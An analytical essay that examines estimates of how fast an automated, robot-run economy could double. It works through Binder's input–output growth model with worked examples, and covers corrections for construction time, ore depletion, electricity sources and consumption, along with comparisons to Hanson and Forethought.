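Physical Intelligence's results support Binder's view that robots can do such tasks, but their speed and durability, which Brooks doubts, still affect the cost. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, but took much longer. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT says that robots without a sense of force also work slowly, so that they have time to see and correct their mistakes (Punto Informatico's *I robot umanoidi fanno kung fu, ma non sanno aprire una porta*). At a quarter of human speed, Binder's $30,000 robot would still pay for itself in 24 weeks, but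 the robot in the 22-month case would take seven years.

Robot fingers wear out even with better control, but designers can often leave them out. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on a robot's arm so that it never has to grip them. This would work better in new factories designed for machines than for repairs in old ones, where bolts, valves and connectors are still made for human hands.

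## Calculating the maximum growth rate from input–output tables

Growth can be slow even if robots are cheap, because every robot also needs machine tools, a building and a power supply, and the industries that make those need machines of their own. To calculate the maximum growth rate, a forecaster has to trace each industry's purchases back through its suppliers and find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow while still supplying one another. Forecasters can do this by applying von Neumann's growth model to the data in input–output tables.

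The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables in the 1930s. Binder explains that the US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the answers into tables. An entry for aluminium smelting might record how much ore and electricity go into each dollar of aluminium, and one for aircraft how much aluminium goes into each dollar of aircraft. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The tables take years to produce, so the latest set covers 2017.

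In 1945 Leontief used input–output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners took up the method to study how fast industry could remobilise. The steel forecast suggests that industries change what they buy slowly enough for a table to stay useful for several years. It is weaker evidence that a table would stay useful in an economy like the one in Binder's results, where some industries have more than ten times their present share of output.

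### The balance equation

In an economy that reinvests everything, each industry's output has three uses. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces capital that has worn out, and the rest becomes new capital. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- **x** is a list of yearly outputs, with one number for each industry.
- **A** is the input–output table, expressed per unit of output. Each entry is the amount of one product that an industry uses up to make one unit of its own.
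- **B** records physical capital. Each entry is the amount of one product that an industry must have installed for every unit it makes per year.
- **D** records wear. Each entry is the amount of one product that an industry must buy each year to replace worn-out capital, again per unit of output. If all capital wore out at the same rate, D would be that rate multiplied by B.
- **g** is the growth rate, which is the unknown.

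Bx is the economy's total capital stock. To grow at rate g, the economy has to add gBx to that stock each year. The calculation sets people's consumption and foreign trade to zero, so neither appears in the equation.

With only one industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − a) / b − w, where a is the share of output the industry uses up as materials, b is its capital per unit of yearly output, and w is the yearly rate of wear. An industry that uses up half of what it makes, needs a dollar of capital per dollar of yearly output, and loses 10% of its capital a year could grow at a rate of 40% a year. The fraction (1 − a) / b is value added divided by capital, a ratio anyone can look up for a real industry.

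### Solving a two-industry economy by hand

The one-industry formula can't show how a shortage in one industry holds back another. The table describes an invented economy that makes only machines and materials.

| Requirement | For one machine a year | For one unit of materials a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up, such as cutting tools | 0 | 0.1 |
| Materials used up | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Machines installed | 0.5 | 1.0 |
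| Installed machines that wear out each year (10%) | 0.05 | 0.1 |

If the economy makes m machines and s units of materials a year, the balance for materials is

s = 0.4m + 0.2s

which gives s = 0.5m. The economy needs half a unit of materials for each machine it makes, counting the materials used to make materials. The balance for machines is

m = 0.1s + 0.1(0.5m + s) + g(0.5m + s)

Replacing s with 0.5m gives m = 0.05m + 0.1m + gm, so g is 0.85. The doubling time is 0.69 / 0.85, or about 0.8 years.

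An economy with 100 installed machines would use 50 to make machines and 50 to make materials. At that size, it would make 100 machines and 50 units of materials a year. Of the new machines, 5 would be used up as tools in making materials, 10 would replace worn-out machines and 85 would add to the stock.

The machine industry appears to grow much faster when considered on its own. Each installed machine makes two more a year, or 1.9 after wear, which suggests a doubling time of between four and five months. The true doubling time is more than twice as long, mainly because half of the machines have to work in the materials industry. An estimate based on one type of factory underestimates the doubling time in this way whenever its suppliers need a lot of capital.

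This example has so far treated workers as free. Suppose instead that both industries need an extra 0.1 of capital per unit of yearly output, in the form of robots. The machine industry makes the robots, and they also wear out at 10% a year. The capital needed for each machine of yearly output rises from 1 to 1.15, and the balance becomes 1 = 0.05 + 0.115 + 1.15g. The growth rate falls to about 0.73, and the doubling time rises to about 11 months. If the robots cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.28 and the doubling time rises to two and a half years.

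Running the machines for longer would raise the growth rate. If each machine worked twice as many hours without wearing out any faster per year, the economy would need only half as much capital for the same output. With free workers, the growth rate would then rise from 0.85 to 1.8.

The economy reaches these rates only if it has the right mix of industries. If 25 of its 100 machines made machines and 75 made materials, it would produce 50 machines a year, and most of the materials industry would sit idle. After subtracting tools and wear, the stock would grow by 37.5 machines instead of 85. The economy could correct this by putting every new machine into machine-making, but that would take time.

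### From two industries to hundreds

A computer can solve these hundreds of equations by repeating one step. It starts with any mix of industries and calculates the total output needed to build a second copy of their capital within a year, including indirect inputs and replacements for worn-out capital. It then treats that output as the new mix and repeats the calculation. After enough rounds, the proportions stop changing, so each round multiplies every industry's output by the same factor.

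That factor is 1/g, which is about 1.18 in the two-industry economy. The economy would therefore need 1.18 years to make a second set of machines if the new ones stood idle until the set was complete. Its doubling time is only 0.8 years because new machines start work straight away.

Mathematicians call the final mix an eigenvector and the factor an eigenvalue. The equations have other solutions, but those require some industries to produce negative amounts. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* relies on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which guarantees that exactly one mix has positive output in every industry. Strictly, the theorem requires every industry to supply all the others, at least indirectly. Industries that supply no other industry, such as toymakers, produce nothing in the fastest-growing mix.

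Von Neumann's original model, in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), is more general. It treats an economy as a set of production processes. According to the abstract printed with the 1971 reprint, these processes can be circular, with two goods each used to make the other. There can also be more processes than goods, so the central problem is to find which processes the economy would use. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, adds that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. A household would be another process, turning food into labour much as a robot factory turns steel into labour.

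An input–output table gives only one process per industry, the average of what its plants did in the survey year. Binder's "maximum" is therefore the fastest growth possible with average American methods of 2017. The true von Neumann rate would be at least as high, because it is the growth rate of the best combination of all known processes, including other ways of making steel or machine tools.

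### Binder's data

Binder says the tables cover 402 industries. In his calculation, he uses the 398 whose products the tables also list separately and adds one industry for robots and another for computing. The table below shows where the numbers come from and what each source leaves uncertain.

| Part of the calculation | Source | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and services each industry uses up | BEA tables for 2017, 398 products | One average recipe per industry |
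| Amount of capital | BEA fixed-asset accounts, about 70 industries | Each detailed industry gets the average for its group |
| Kinds of capital | About 60 types of equipment and structure | Where details are missing, the industry gets the national mix |
| Wear | BEA: 10–20% a year for equipment, 2–4% for structures | Includes obsolescence as well as physical wear |
| Hours and spare capacity | Census survey of plants, with other statistics for mining, power and construction | Managers estimate what their plants could make |
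| Public infrastructure | $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water systems, $0.7 trillion of public power | Binder divides it among industries by their use of transport and utilities |

Private firms depend on roads and water mains that don't appear in their own accounts. Including this public infrastructure raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion, which lowers the calculated growth rate.

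No detailed statistics exist for an industry that mass-produces capable robots, so Binder models one on similar industries. He assumes that its factories resemble car plants and that its purchases are a weighted mix of those made by producers of machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%). For computing, he uses the accounts of existing data-processing firms, but increases their electricity use and assumes that chips make up about half the value of their capital. In the model, every industry then buys robots and computing in proportion to what it now pays its workers.

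Binder relied heavily on AI to write the appendices that describe this procedure. A reader would struggle to spot an error in matching 60 types of asset to 398 products, so there is little reason to trust the second decimal place of the growth rates until someone else redoes the calculation. In May 2026, Binder revised the treatment of robots and computing, which lowered the rates moderately.

The one-industry formula gives a rough check on the overall result. US GDP, which is value added for the whole economy, was about $19.5 trillion in 2017. Dividing it by $34 trillion of capital gives 0.57 a year, or roughly 0.5 after wear. This is reasonably close to Binder's lowest free-labour figure, 0.61, given how crude the comparison is. A fast growth rate therefore comes from how much the economy produces relative to its capital, not from a subtle feature of the tables.

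### The growth rates

The table shows Binder's results before any correction for construction time, depletion or consumption. Doubling times are in brackets.

| Utilisation | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current operations | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
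| Emergency, with staff around the clock | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Utilisation matters so much because it changes the amount of capital needed. Binder divides each industry's capital by the factor by which its output could rise with the same plant. He leaves material inputs unchanged, since a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the plant runs. The gain varies widely between industries. He puts construction at 40 hours a week and utilities at an effective 140, so going to 168 hours would let a crane do about four times as much work but a power station produce only about a fifth more.

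Binder assumes that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however hard it works. This is reasonable for a pipeline, which mostly corrodes, but not for a lathe, which wears with use. If all wear rose in line with output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower at emergency utilisation and 0.09 lower at 168 hours a week. This correction is fairly small, and another would raise the growth rate, because much of what the accounts record as wear is obsolescence, which doesn't happen if technology stands still.

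The cost of robots and computers matters more than Binder sometimes suggests. In his essay for AI Frontiers, he writes that even a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but in his own results it cuts the growth rate by about 40%. The economy would then double every 2.1 years, which is still far faster than today's economy grows. After ten years it would be 27 times its original size, compared with more than 250 times at the central cost.

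Robot costs add a roughly proportional amount to 1/g, the years an economy takes to produce its own capital, so the growth rate can be estimated for other costs. At current utilisation, 1/g is 1.64 years with free labour and 1.79 years with Binder's central costs, so replacing workers adds about 0.15 years. Tenfold costs add about 1.4 years. Threefold costs should therefore add about 0.45 years, for a total of 2.1 years, a growth rate of 0.48 per year and a doubling time of about 17 months.

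The same method shows that Binder's tenfold test is too mild for computing. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power extends to a hundred times the central value. Binder assumes ten cents of robot capital per dollar of physical labour and five cents of data centre capital per dollar of labour of any kind, so computing probably accounts for at least a third of the added 0.15 years. Multiplying that third by a hundred would add about five years, and the economy would then take four or five years to double. Cheaper computing could soon shorten that doubling time, though the rest of the calculation assumes no such progress.

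### What a fast-growing economy would make

The calculation also gives the share of output that each industry has in the fastest-growing mix. The figures below use central labour costs.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1 times |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
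| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 times |
| Robots | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

These eight industries account for almost two-thirds of output. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, since they use current prices, which would change a great deal in such an economy. He considers the multiples in the last column more informative.

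In the fastest-growing economy, robots and data centres together would make up less than 2% of output. Most of the output would be the excavators, furnaces, presses and buildings that the robots work with. Construction and machinery account for more than a third, so an error in the data for either would affect the growth rate far more than the same percentage error in the price of a robot. Halving the cost of building a factory would raise growth more than halving the cost of a humanoid robot.

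The shares also show that little of today's economy matters for growth. Binder points out that the network would need AI to replace only the people who build, machine, mine and move things and those who design and manage that work, not doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But an economy that now devotes about 1% of its output to machinery can't quickly raise that to 17%, so the maximum growth rate doesn't predict growth in the first few years.

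### The check on other countries

American industry might be unusually good at reproducing itself, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He used internationally comparable tables for 2018 that divide each economy into only 45 industries.

Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, the growth rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, so the doubling times range from 1.8 years to 1 year. The rate is 0.50 for Japan and 0.54 for the United States. Ireland's rate is 1.14 because multinational companies book profits there on goods they make with equipment elsewhere. The United Kingdom's is 0.92, which Binder attributes to poor data on its capital.

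The comparison suggests that the result is roughly the right size. The doubling time is under five years in every country, and over three months in every country with believable data. The comparison is less informative about the differences between countries. Germany is a major exporter of machinery, yet it has the lowest growth rate, barely more than half that of France. This seems more likely to reflect how statisticians in the two countries value capital than any real French advantage in building factories. Binder excluded the two countries with obvious data problems, but milder versions of the same problems could affect the other 16.

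Binder also argues that the international figures are too low, because the less detailed tables give the United States 0.54 instead of 0.61. He attributes the gap to the smaller number of industries and expects more detailed tables to raise the other countries' rates by a similar amount. This is plausible, but the two US calculations also use different capital data and different assumptions about what new capital consists of. Determining how much each difference contributes to the gap would require changing one at a time.

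China, the largest manufacturer, is missing because Binder couldn't find reliable data for it. He expects its rate to be somewhat higher because Chinese industry uses more labour relative to its capital.

### Where the method could mislead

The growth rate doesn't depend on the 2017 prices used to measure steel and electricity in dollars, as long as every buyer pays the same price for the same product. Suppose that in the two-industry economy a machine costs $1 and a unit of materials costs 50 cents. A dollar of machines now uses only 20 cents of materials, while a dollar of materials uses 20 cents of machines and needs $2 of installed capital. Every entry that links the two industries has changed, but solving the equations again still gives 0.85.

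Measuring inputs in dollars does cause errors when one industry makes many products. A dollar spent on "electronics" could buy a cheap speaker or part of an advanced chip, and the table lists the same inputs for both. If a growing network mostly needed the product that is harder to make, the average recipe would understate the inputs required. So even a table with 398 industries can hide a bottleneck, such as a type of machine that only one company knows how to make.

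The capital data describe average plants, whereas a growing network consists mostly of new ones. New plants usually have better equipment, which suggests that the calculation underestimates growth. However, the BEA records capital at its depreciated value. A plant that cost $10 million to build may appear in the accounts at $5 million halfway through its life while still producing as much as ever. Building another would take the full $10 million worth of equipment.

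This could be a serious error. If new plants in the two-industry economy needed twice as much capital as the accounts show, the growth rate would fall from 0.85 to 0.38, or to 0.48 if the plants were also too new to need any replacements. No correction is needed if ageing machines lose output as fast as they lose value, which is roughly the assumption behind the accounts. The right correction is probably between these extremes and will vary by industry, because an old power station may run almost as well as a new one, while an old chip plant may be nearly useless.

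Binder's capital data also cover only equipment and structures, not inventories or land. Factories hold stocks of parts and half-finished goods, which have to double along with everything else. In the two-industry economy, a stock equal to five weeks of each industry's output would lower the growth rate from 0.85 to about 0.73, the same effect as adding the robots. Nobody has to manufacture land, so it affects growth only if suitable sites run out or become difficult to prepare.

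The calculation leaves out foreign trade, so it assumes that American plants could make the many components American industries now import, using the same inputs and capital as the goods they already make. This is reasonable for steel but doubtful for products that American firms mainly design, using manufactured parts they buy from others, because the table then mostly records the inputs to design. A table for the whole world would avoid this problem, since the world has no imports.

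One clear bias makes the calculated growth rate too low. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* notes that the Part 1 figures include things firms buy for their human workers. If a mining company pays for its miners' lunches, the table counts the lunches as an input to ore production. The table also counts office space, vehicle cabs and personnel systems.

These problems bias the estimate in different directions. None of them would turn a doubling time of one year into one of twenty, but a twofold error is easy to imagine. The calculation also leaves open whether anybody would build such an economy. A comment posted with a copy of Forethought's podcast interview with Binder points out that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is.

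### Two shorter calculations from Forethought

The appendix to Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* contains two simpler estimates, both of which end at about a year. The one they trust more compares the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the capital it uses. In 2022 these were $2.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion, so manufacturing would need about two years to produce its own value in capital. (Their text gives both figures in billions and prints the formula upside down, but neither slip affects the answer.)

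This is the one-industry formula with no allowance for wear, and it gives a growth rate of 0.48 per year. The doubling time is about 1.4 years rather than two because new factories would start producing before the two years were up. Subtracting 8% a year for wear would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.7 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then consider what the ratio leaves out. Large factories often take more than a year to build, which they treat as a minor correction. Human labour makes up very roughly half of the cost of production, and robots wouldn't be entirely free, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from working day and night to outweigh this. They also suppose that superhuman AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from two years to between six months and one year.

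The last step determines the result but has the least supporting evidence. It uses their estimates that AI-directed labour would raise output by a factor of two for workers and three for firms, which look too high for the reasons given earlier. They reduce the combined factor of six to between two and four because new factories would be hard to build quickly. Without this step, the method supports a doubling time of one and a half to two years.

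Their other estimate is the robot payback calculation described earlier. Its initial payback time of five months assumes that a $100,000 robot replaces labourers who each earn $40,000 a year, and that it works three times as many hours as one labourer and does twice as much per hour. Because the result depends on wages that would not last, its agreement with the other method is only weak evidence.

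### How independent the estimates are

| Estimate | Main data | Starting doubling time | Why it is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Assumed shares of output and the trend in computer prices | 18 months | Computers that can replace workers keep getting cheaper |
| Forethought, factories | Value added and capital in US manufacturing | 2 years, then 1 year or less | Factories produce half their value in a year, and AI manages them better |
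| Forethought, robots | US wages and robot prices | 5 months, then 1 year or less | Robots earn back their price quickly |
| Binder | 398 US industries | 0.9 to 1.2 years, up to emergency utilisation | The whole economy produces a lot relative to its capital |

Binder and Arnscheidt suggested the factory method that Forethought uses, and Forethought's and Binder's calculations both use the BEA's accounts, so the two estimates aren't independent. If those accounts understate what a new factory costs, both estimates overstate how fast industry can grow. Forethought reaches one year only by assuming that AI makes factories more productive, whereas Binder reaches it with present methods by counting the whole supply chain and letting machines run for longer.

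Only Hanson worked separately, a quarter of a century earlier, using growth theory instead of industrial statistics. But the fast growth in his model comes from falling computer prices, while Binder holds all technology fixed. With technology fixed, Hanson's model gives no steady growth.

His estimate of 18 months is also sensitive to small changes. When he raises each input's share of output by 20%, and lowers general technical progress to keep today's growth rate the same, the doubling time falls to less than six months. He ignores wear and assumes new capital is ready for use at once. His answer is therefore similar to Binder's mostly by luck.

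Binder's equation assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many mines, mills and factories would make exactly twice as much, while Hanson assumes that doubling every input raises output only about 1.7 times. If Hanson were right, each doubling of capital would lower the growth rate by about 15%. An economy that began at Binder's rate of 0.79 a year would be growing at 0.36 a year after five doublings, a rate at which doubling again takes almost two years.

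Hanson himself notes that growth theory often favours constant or even increasing returns. That seems right for factories, because a second identical plant should produce as much as the first if it has the same supplies. Mines are the main exception, because a second mine usually has to work a poorer deposit.

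## Correcting for construction time, energy, raw materials and consumption

Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling time of ten and a half months, is for an economy that runs its plants around the clock with robots at his central cost. The rate leaves out construction time, poorer ores, the depletion of oil and gas, and what people consume. Correcting for all of these makes the doubling time more than twice as long.

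### Construction time

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to new capital and that capital starting to produce. Suppose a network with capital K makes aK of new capital a year after replacing what wears out, and that new capital takes τ years to start work. The capital that starts work today left the factories τ years ago, when the network was smaller. At a steady growth rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

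g = a × e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be found by repeated guesses. With a = 0.79 and a lag of half a year, a first guess of 0.79 on the right-hand side gives 0.53. Putting 0.53 back in gives 0.61, then 0.58, and the answer settles at 0.59. The doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 14. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets almost the same result, 0.58, by applying a half-year lag to all capital in the full set of industries.

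The same lag does more harm when growth is faster, because the network grows more while the materials wait. The table applies the formula to a half-year lag. The first three rates are Binder's results for tenfold robot and computing costs at current utilisation, central costs at emergency utilisation, and central costs with every plant running all week. The last row is hypothetical.

| Growth rate without a lag | Growth rate with a half-year lag | Share of growth lost | Doubling time with the lag |
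|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.29 | 13% | 2.4 years |
| 0.79 | 0.59 | 25% | 14 months |
| 1.26 | 0.83 | 34% | 10 months |
| 10 | 2.65 | 73% | 3 months |

In the last row, the factories can produce new capital equal to their own value every five weeks, but the network still takes three months to double. Speeding up the machines therefore shortens the doubling time less and less unless construction also gets faster.

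The lag should be the average time that capital sits idle before the factory opens. This is about half the construction time, because builders pour the foundations early and install the last machines just before opening. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which gives a lag of 12 weeks. Most factories take one to two years to build. The table uses the halving rule with Binder's results for the full set of industries, and gives equipment a lag of about five weeks for transport and installation.

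| Time to build a structure | Average lag | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, slightly longer than Tesla Shanghai | 3 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.66 | 13 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.48 | 17 months |

Even if every structure took four years to build, the economy would double in under a year and a half. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut construction time to between three and six months. That seems possible for a plain factory building, though concrete still needs time to harden.

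Binder uses one lag for all structures and another for everything else, with no separate lags for chip plants and nuclear power stations, which usually take several years to build. The one-industry formula gives a rough correction. If nine-tenths of the capital waits half a year and one-tenth waits 18 months, as it might for a chip plant that takes three years to build, the growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.56. If that tenth waits three years, as it might for a slow nuclear station, the rate falls to 0.50.

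Buyers have recently waited years for large transformers, but they spend much of that time waiting for a place in the factory's schedule. On the fastest growth path, transformer factories grow in step with everything else, so this queue disappears and only the time needed to make and deliver a transformer counts. But the queue still matters during the build-up from today's economy.

Binder's lags look too short because the halving rule covers construction but not the time a finished factory needs to reach full output, when all of its capital is tied up. Tesla's Model 3 line took almost a year to go from its first cars to its planned weekly rate. If output rises steadily over a year, the effect is similar to an extra half-year lag on both the building and its equipment. For a factory that takes a year to build, this lowers the growth rate from 0.66 to about 0.54. But Tesla's line was unusually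 troubled, and the tenth copy of a working plant should start up faster than the first.

Forecasters can easily count a delay twice. Capital data already include some of the cost of waiting, because investors expect interest on money tied up during construction. At 5% interest, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital. Strictly, the exponent should therefore be (g − r)τ, where r is the interest rate already in the data. For a half-year lag, this changes the growth rate only from 0.59 to 0.60, so Binder ignores it. Adding the construction time to the doubling time is a worse mistake. If the doubling time is 10.5 months without the lag, adding six months gives 16.5 months instead of 14. If the doubling time already allows for lags, adding the construction time counts the whole delay again.

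### Why metals cost little growth and oil costs much

Copper is the most important metal that gets harder to mine. The grade of the ore mined, which is the share of the rock that is metal, has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now, so a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of rock. At half today's grade it would take 400. The mine would need about twice as many diggers, trucks and mills, but the amount of smelting would stay the same, because the mill delivers the same concentrate whatever the grade of the ore.

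Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's capital with the same materials would take about as much again, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the grade of the last ore mined would fall to 0.37%. Mining a tonne of copper would then take 1.4 times as much equipment as now. If the economy grew to five times its current size, the grade would be about 0.25% and mining a tonne would take 2.0 times as much equipment as now. At ten times, the grade would be 0.15% and mining a tonne would take 3.3 times as much.

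The estimate for a tenfold economy is uncertain. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, most of the copper is held as atoms inside ordinary minerals instead of in separate grains that a mill can sort out, and freeing it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. There may not be enough ore above that grade. Ten times the copper in use would require about 7 billion tonnes more, while geologists estimate total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion. An economy that doubled every 14 months would reach ten times its size in less than four years.

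Aluminium could replace much of the copper before then. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and already carries most long-distance power. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one for the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. The main drawback is that smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne.

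If mines need more capital for the same output, growth changes little, because mines are a small part of the economy, about 1% of output according to Binder. The growth rate is 0.79 before this correction, and the table shows what it becomes if some or all mines and wells need more capital.

| Mines and wells affected | Twice the capital | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
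| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| All mining, including coal and stone | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

With realistic multiples for each metal, poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. This estimate probably overstates the effect for common metals, since it assumes that nobody switches materials. It is less reliable for rare metals, because spending more may not increase their supply much. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners might have to process 50 to 100 kilograms of material for each kilogram of dysprosium. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

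Unlike copper, oil is mostly burned. Of the roughly 1,570 billion barrels extracted so far, Binder estimates that about a third went into making the capital that exists today. Duplicating that capital would take about 500 billion barrels, or 700 to 1,000 billion including transport and other uses during the build-up. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, enough to double the capital stock once, though much of the oil would come from expensive sources such as oil sands and the Arctic. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than remains.

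Natural gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size, and coal far longer. Companies can turn both into liquid fuel. But burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate, and avoiding this would require running the economy mainly on electricity from other sources.

### Switching to electricity

To estimate what the switch would cost, Binder replaces the fossil fuels in every industry's purchases with electricity. He assumes one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This raises electricity demand by 42%. He then meets all of that demand with a single technology, using a US government laboratory's cost projections.

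| Source of all electricity | Growth rate at 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The growth rates usually quoted are for 2030: 0.45 per year for solar with batteries and 0.50 for nuclear, or doubling times of about 1.5 and 1.4 years. These rates depend on costs falling, even though the rest of the calculation holds technology fixed. At 2023 costs, an economy running on solar power and batteries would take 1.9 years to double.

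Even that may be too fast, because four hours of batteries can't power a factory through the night, and Binder leaves out long-distance transmission and backup. Factories that closed at night would need fewer batteries, but the starting rate of 0.79 is based on factories running day and night. A mix of solar, wind and nuclear power would need less storage than solar alone. Nuclear stations generate power at night, but they take a long time to build, which makes the lag correction larger.

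Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a related calculation after removing capital that exists only to serve human workers, such as offices and vehicle cabs. The economy then grows at 1.15 a year with fossil fuels but only 0.48 with solar power. Solar power plants and their supply chain need almost 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, compared with about a month for makers of machine tools, and that alone would hold growth below 0.64 a year. Removing the capital that serves workers therefore makes the fossil economy grow much faster but leaves the solar economy close to Part 1's 0.45, though this comparison is approximate because the two parts model their solar grids differently.

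In *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, the economist Derek Lemoine (2025) examines whether an economy that makes its own solar panels can keep growing. He adds energy to a standard growth model as an input to production, alongside capital and labour. Making panels also takes energy, so the economy has to divide its energy between making goods and making more panels.

In the simplest case, in which energy is the only input that limits panel production, his equation becomes

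growth rate of energy = share of energy reinvested / energy payback time − yearly wear

The energy payback time is how long a panel takes to produce the energy used to make it, about a year for today's silicon panels. At that payback time, if 4% of panels wear out each year, the economy has to reinvest 4% of its energy to keep its supply constant. If it reinvested half, the supply would grow by 46% a year. With a payback time of 20 years, reinvesting all of the energy would add only 5% a year, slightly more than the 4% lost to wear, and would leave none for making goods.

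Lemoine calls the bad outcome "energy-scarce degrowth". It occurs when panels return too little energy and other inputs can't easily replace energy in making them. Making enough panels to keep output per person constant would then take more energy than the whole economy produces. If robots make the panels, and robots and energy make more robots, energy and robots can grow together indefinitely without new inventions, as long as the panels and robots are productive enough.

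In Lemoine's model, growth depends on crossing this threshold, and people still help to make the final goods. The numerical part of the December 2025 draft is unfinished, so it doesn't yet estimate how fast growth would be. Lemoine cites two analyses in which a whole renewable energy system returns only about five times the energy put into it. If that system lasted 25 years, its payback time would be five years, and the formula would limit growth to 0.16 a year, a doubling time of more than four years. Other researchers he cites think that renewable sources already return much more and are improving. They also count energy in different ways, so the figure of five isn't directly comparable with Binder's payback times. But it is a good reason to calculate the payback time of the complete system, including storage and cables, and not just of a panel.

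### Consumption

Binder uses a standard economic rule to decide how much of the economy's output people would save. If all output went into new capital, the economy would grow at its maximum rate G, so G is also the return on saving. People who expect to be much richer next year value extra goods next year less than extra goods now. If their consumption grows at rate g, that value falls at a rate of η × g, where η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. They may also discount the future at a rate ρ (rho), out of impatience or because they might not live to see it. Saving more is worthwhile until the return just covers both, so G = ρ + ηg, and

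g = (G − ρ) / η

With lags and costlier mining included, G is 0.59. Binder's published growth rate of 0.32 fits a discount rate, ρ, of 0.1 and an η of about 1.5. Estimates of η mostly range from 1 to 2, and the mean in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1.35. If ρ is 0.1, an η of 1 gives a growth rate of 0.49 and an η of 2 gives about 0.25, so the doubling time could be from 17 months to almost three years.

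Binder's simpler figure, in his essay for AI Frontiers, is that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. This implies a doubling time of ten months if it reinvested everything, so the figure appears to leave out lags and depletion. With both included, an economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 28 months, as would the flow of goods to people.

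He considers half a cautious assumption, because countries and companies that reinvested more would overtake the rest. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output, but one reinvested only half, the other would be more than twice its size after two years. At the uncorrected rate of 0.79, an economy that reinvests three-quarters of its output at first consumes half as much as one that reinvests half, but its consumption catches up in about three and a half years and is higher from then on.

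The rule describes a single planner who owns everything and knows the return in advance. Real owners might fear that a government would seize their factories, or voters might insist on higher living standards immediately. The economists in the survey were also choosing values for ordinary economic policy, where nobody expects to become twice as rich within two years.

### Adding up the corrections

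The table applies Binder's corrections in order, each on top of the previous ones. The lags are one month for equipment and six months for structures. The 0.59 in the third row matches the earlier answer for a half-year lag only by coincidence, because it also accounts for costlier mining and uses a shorter lag for equipment.

| Correction | Growth rate at emergency utilisation | Doubling time | Growth rate at 168 hours a week |
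|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond robot and computing costs | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 year | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 |

Consumption is the largest correction and also the least certain, because it depends on what owners and governments choose. Better engineering data would narrow the range for construction time or energy, but nobody can measure how much the owners of an automated economy would save.

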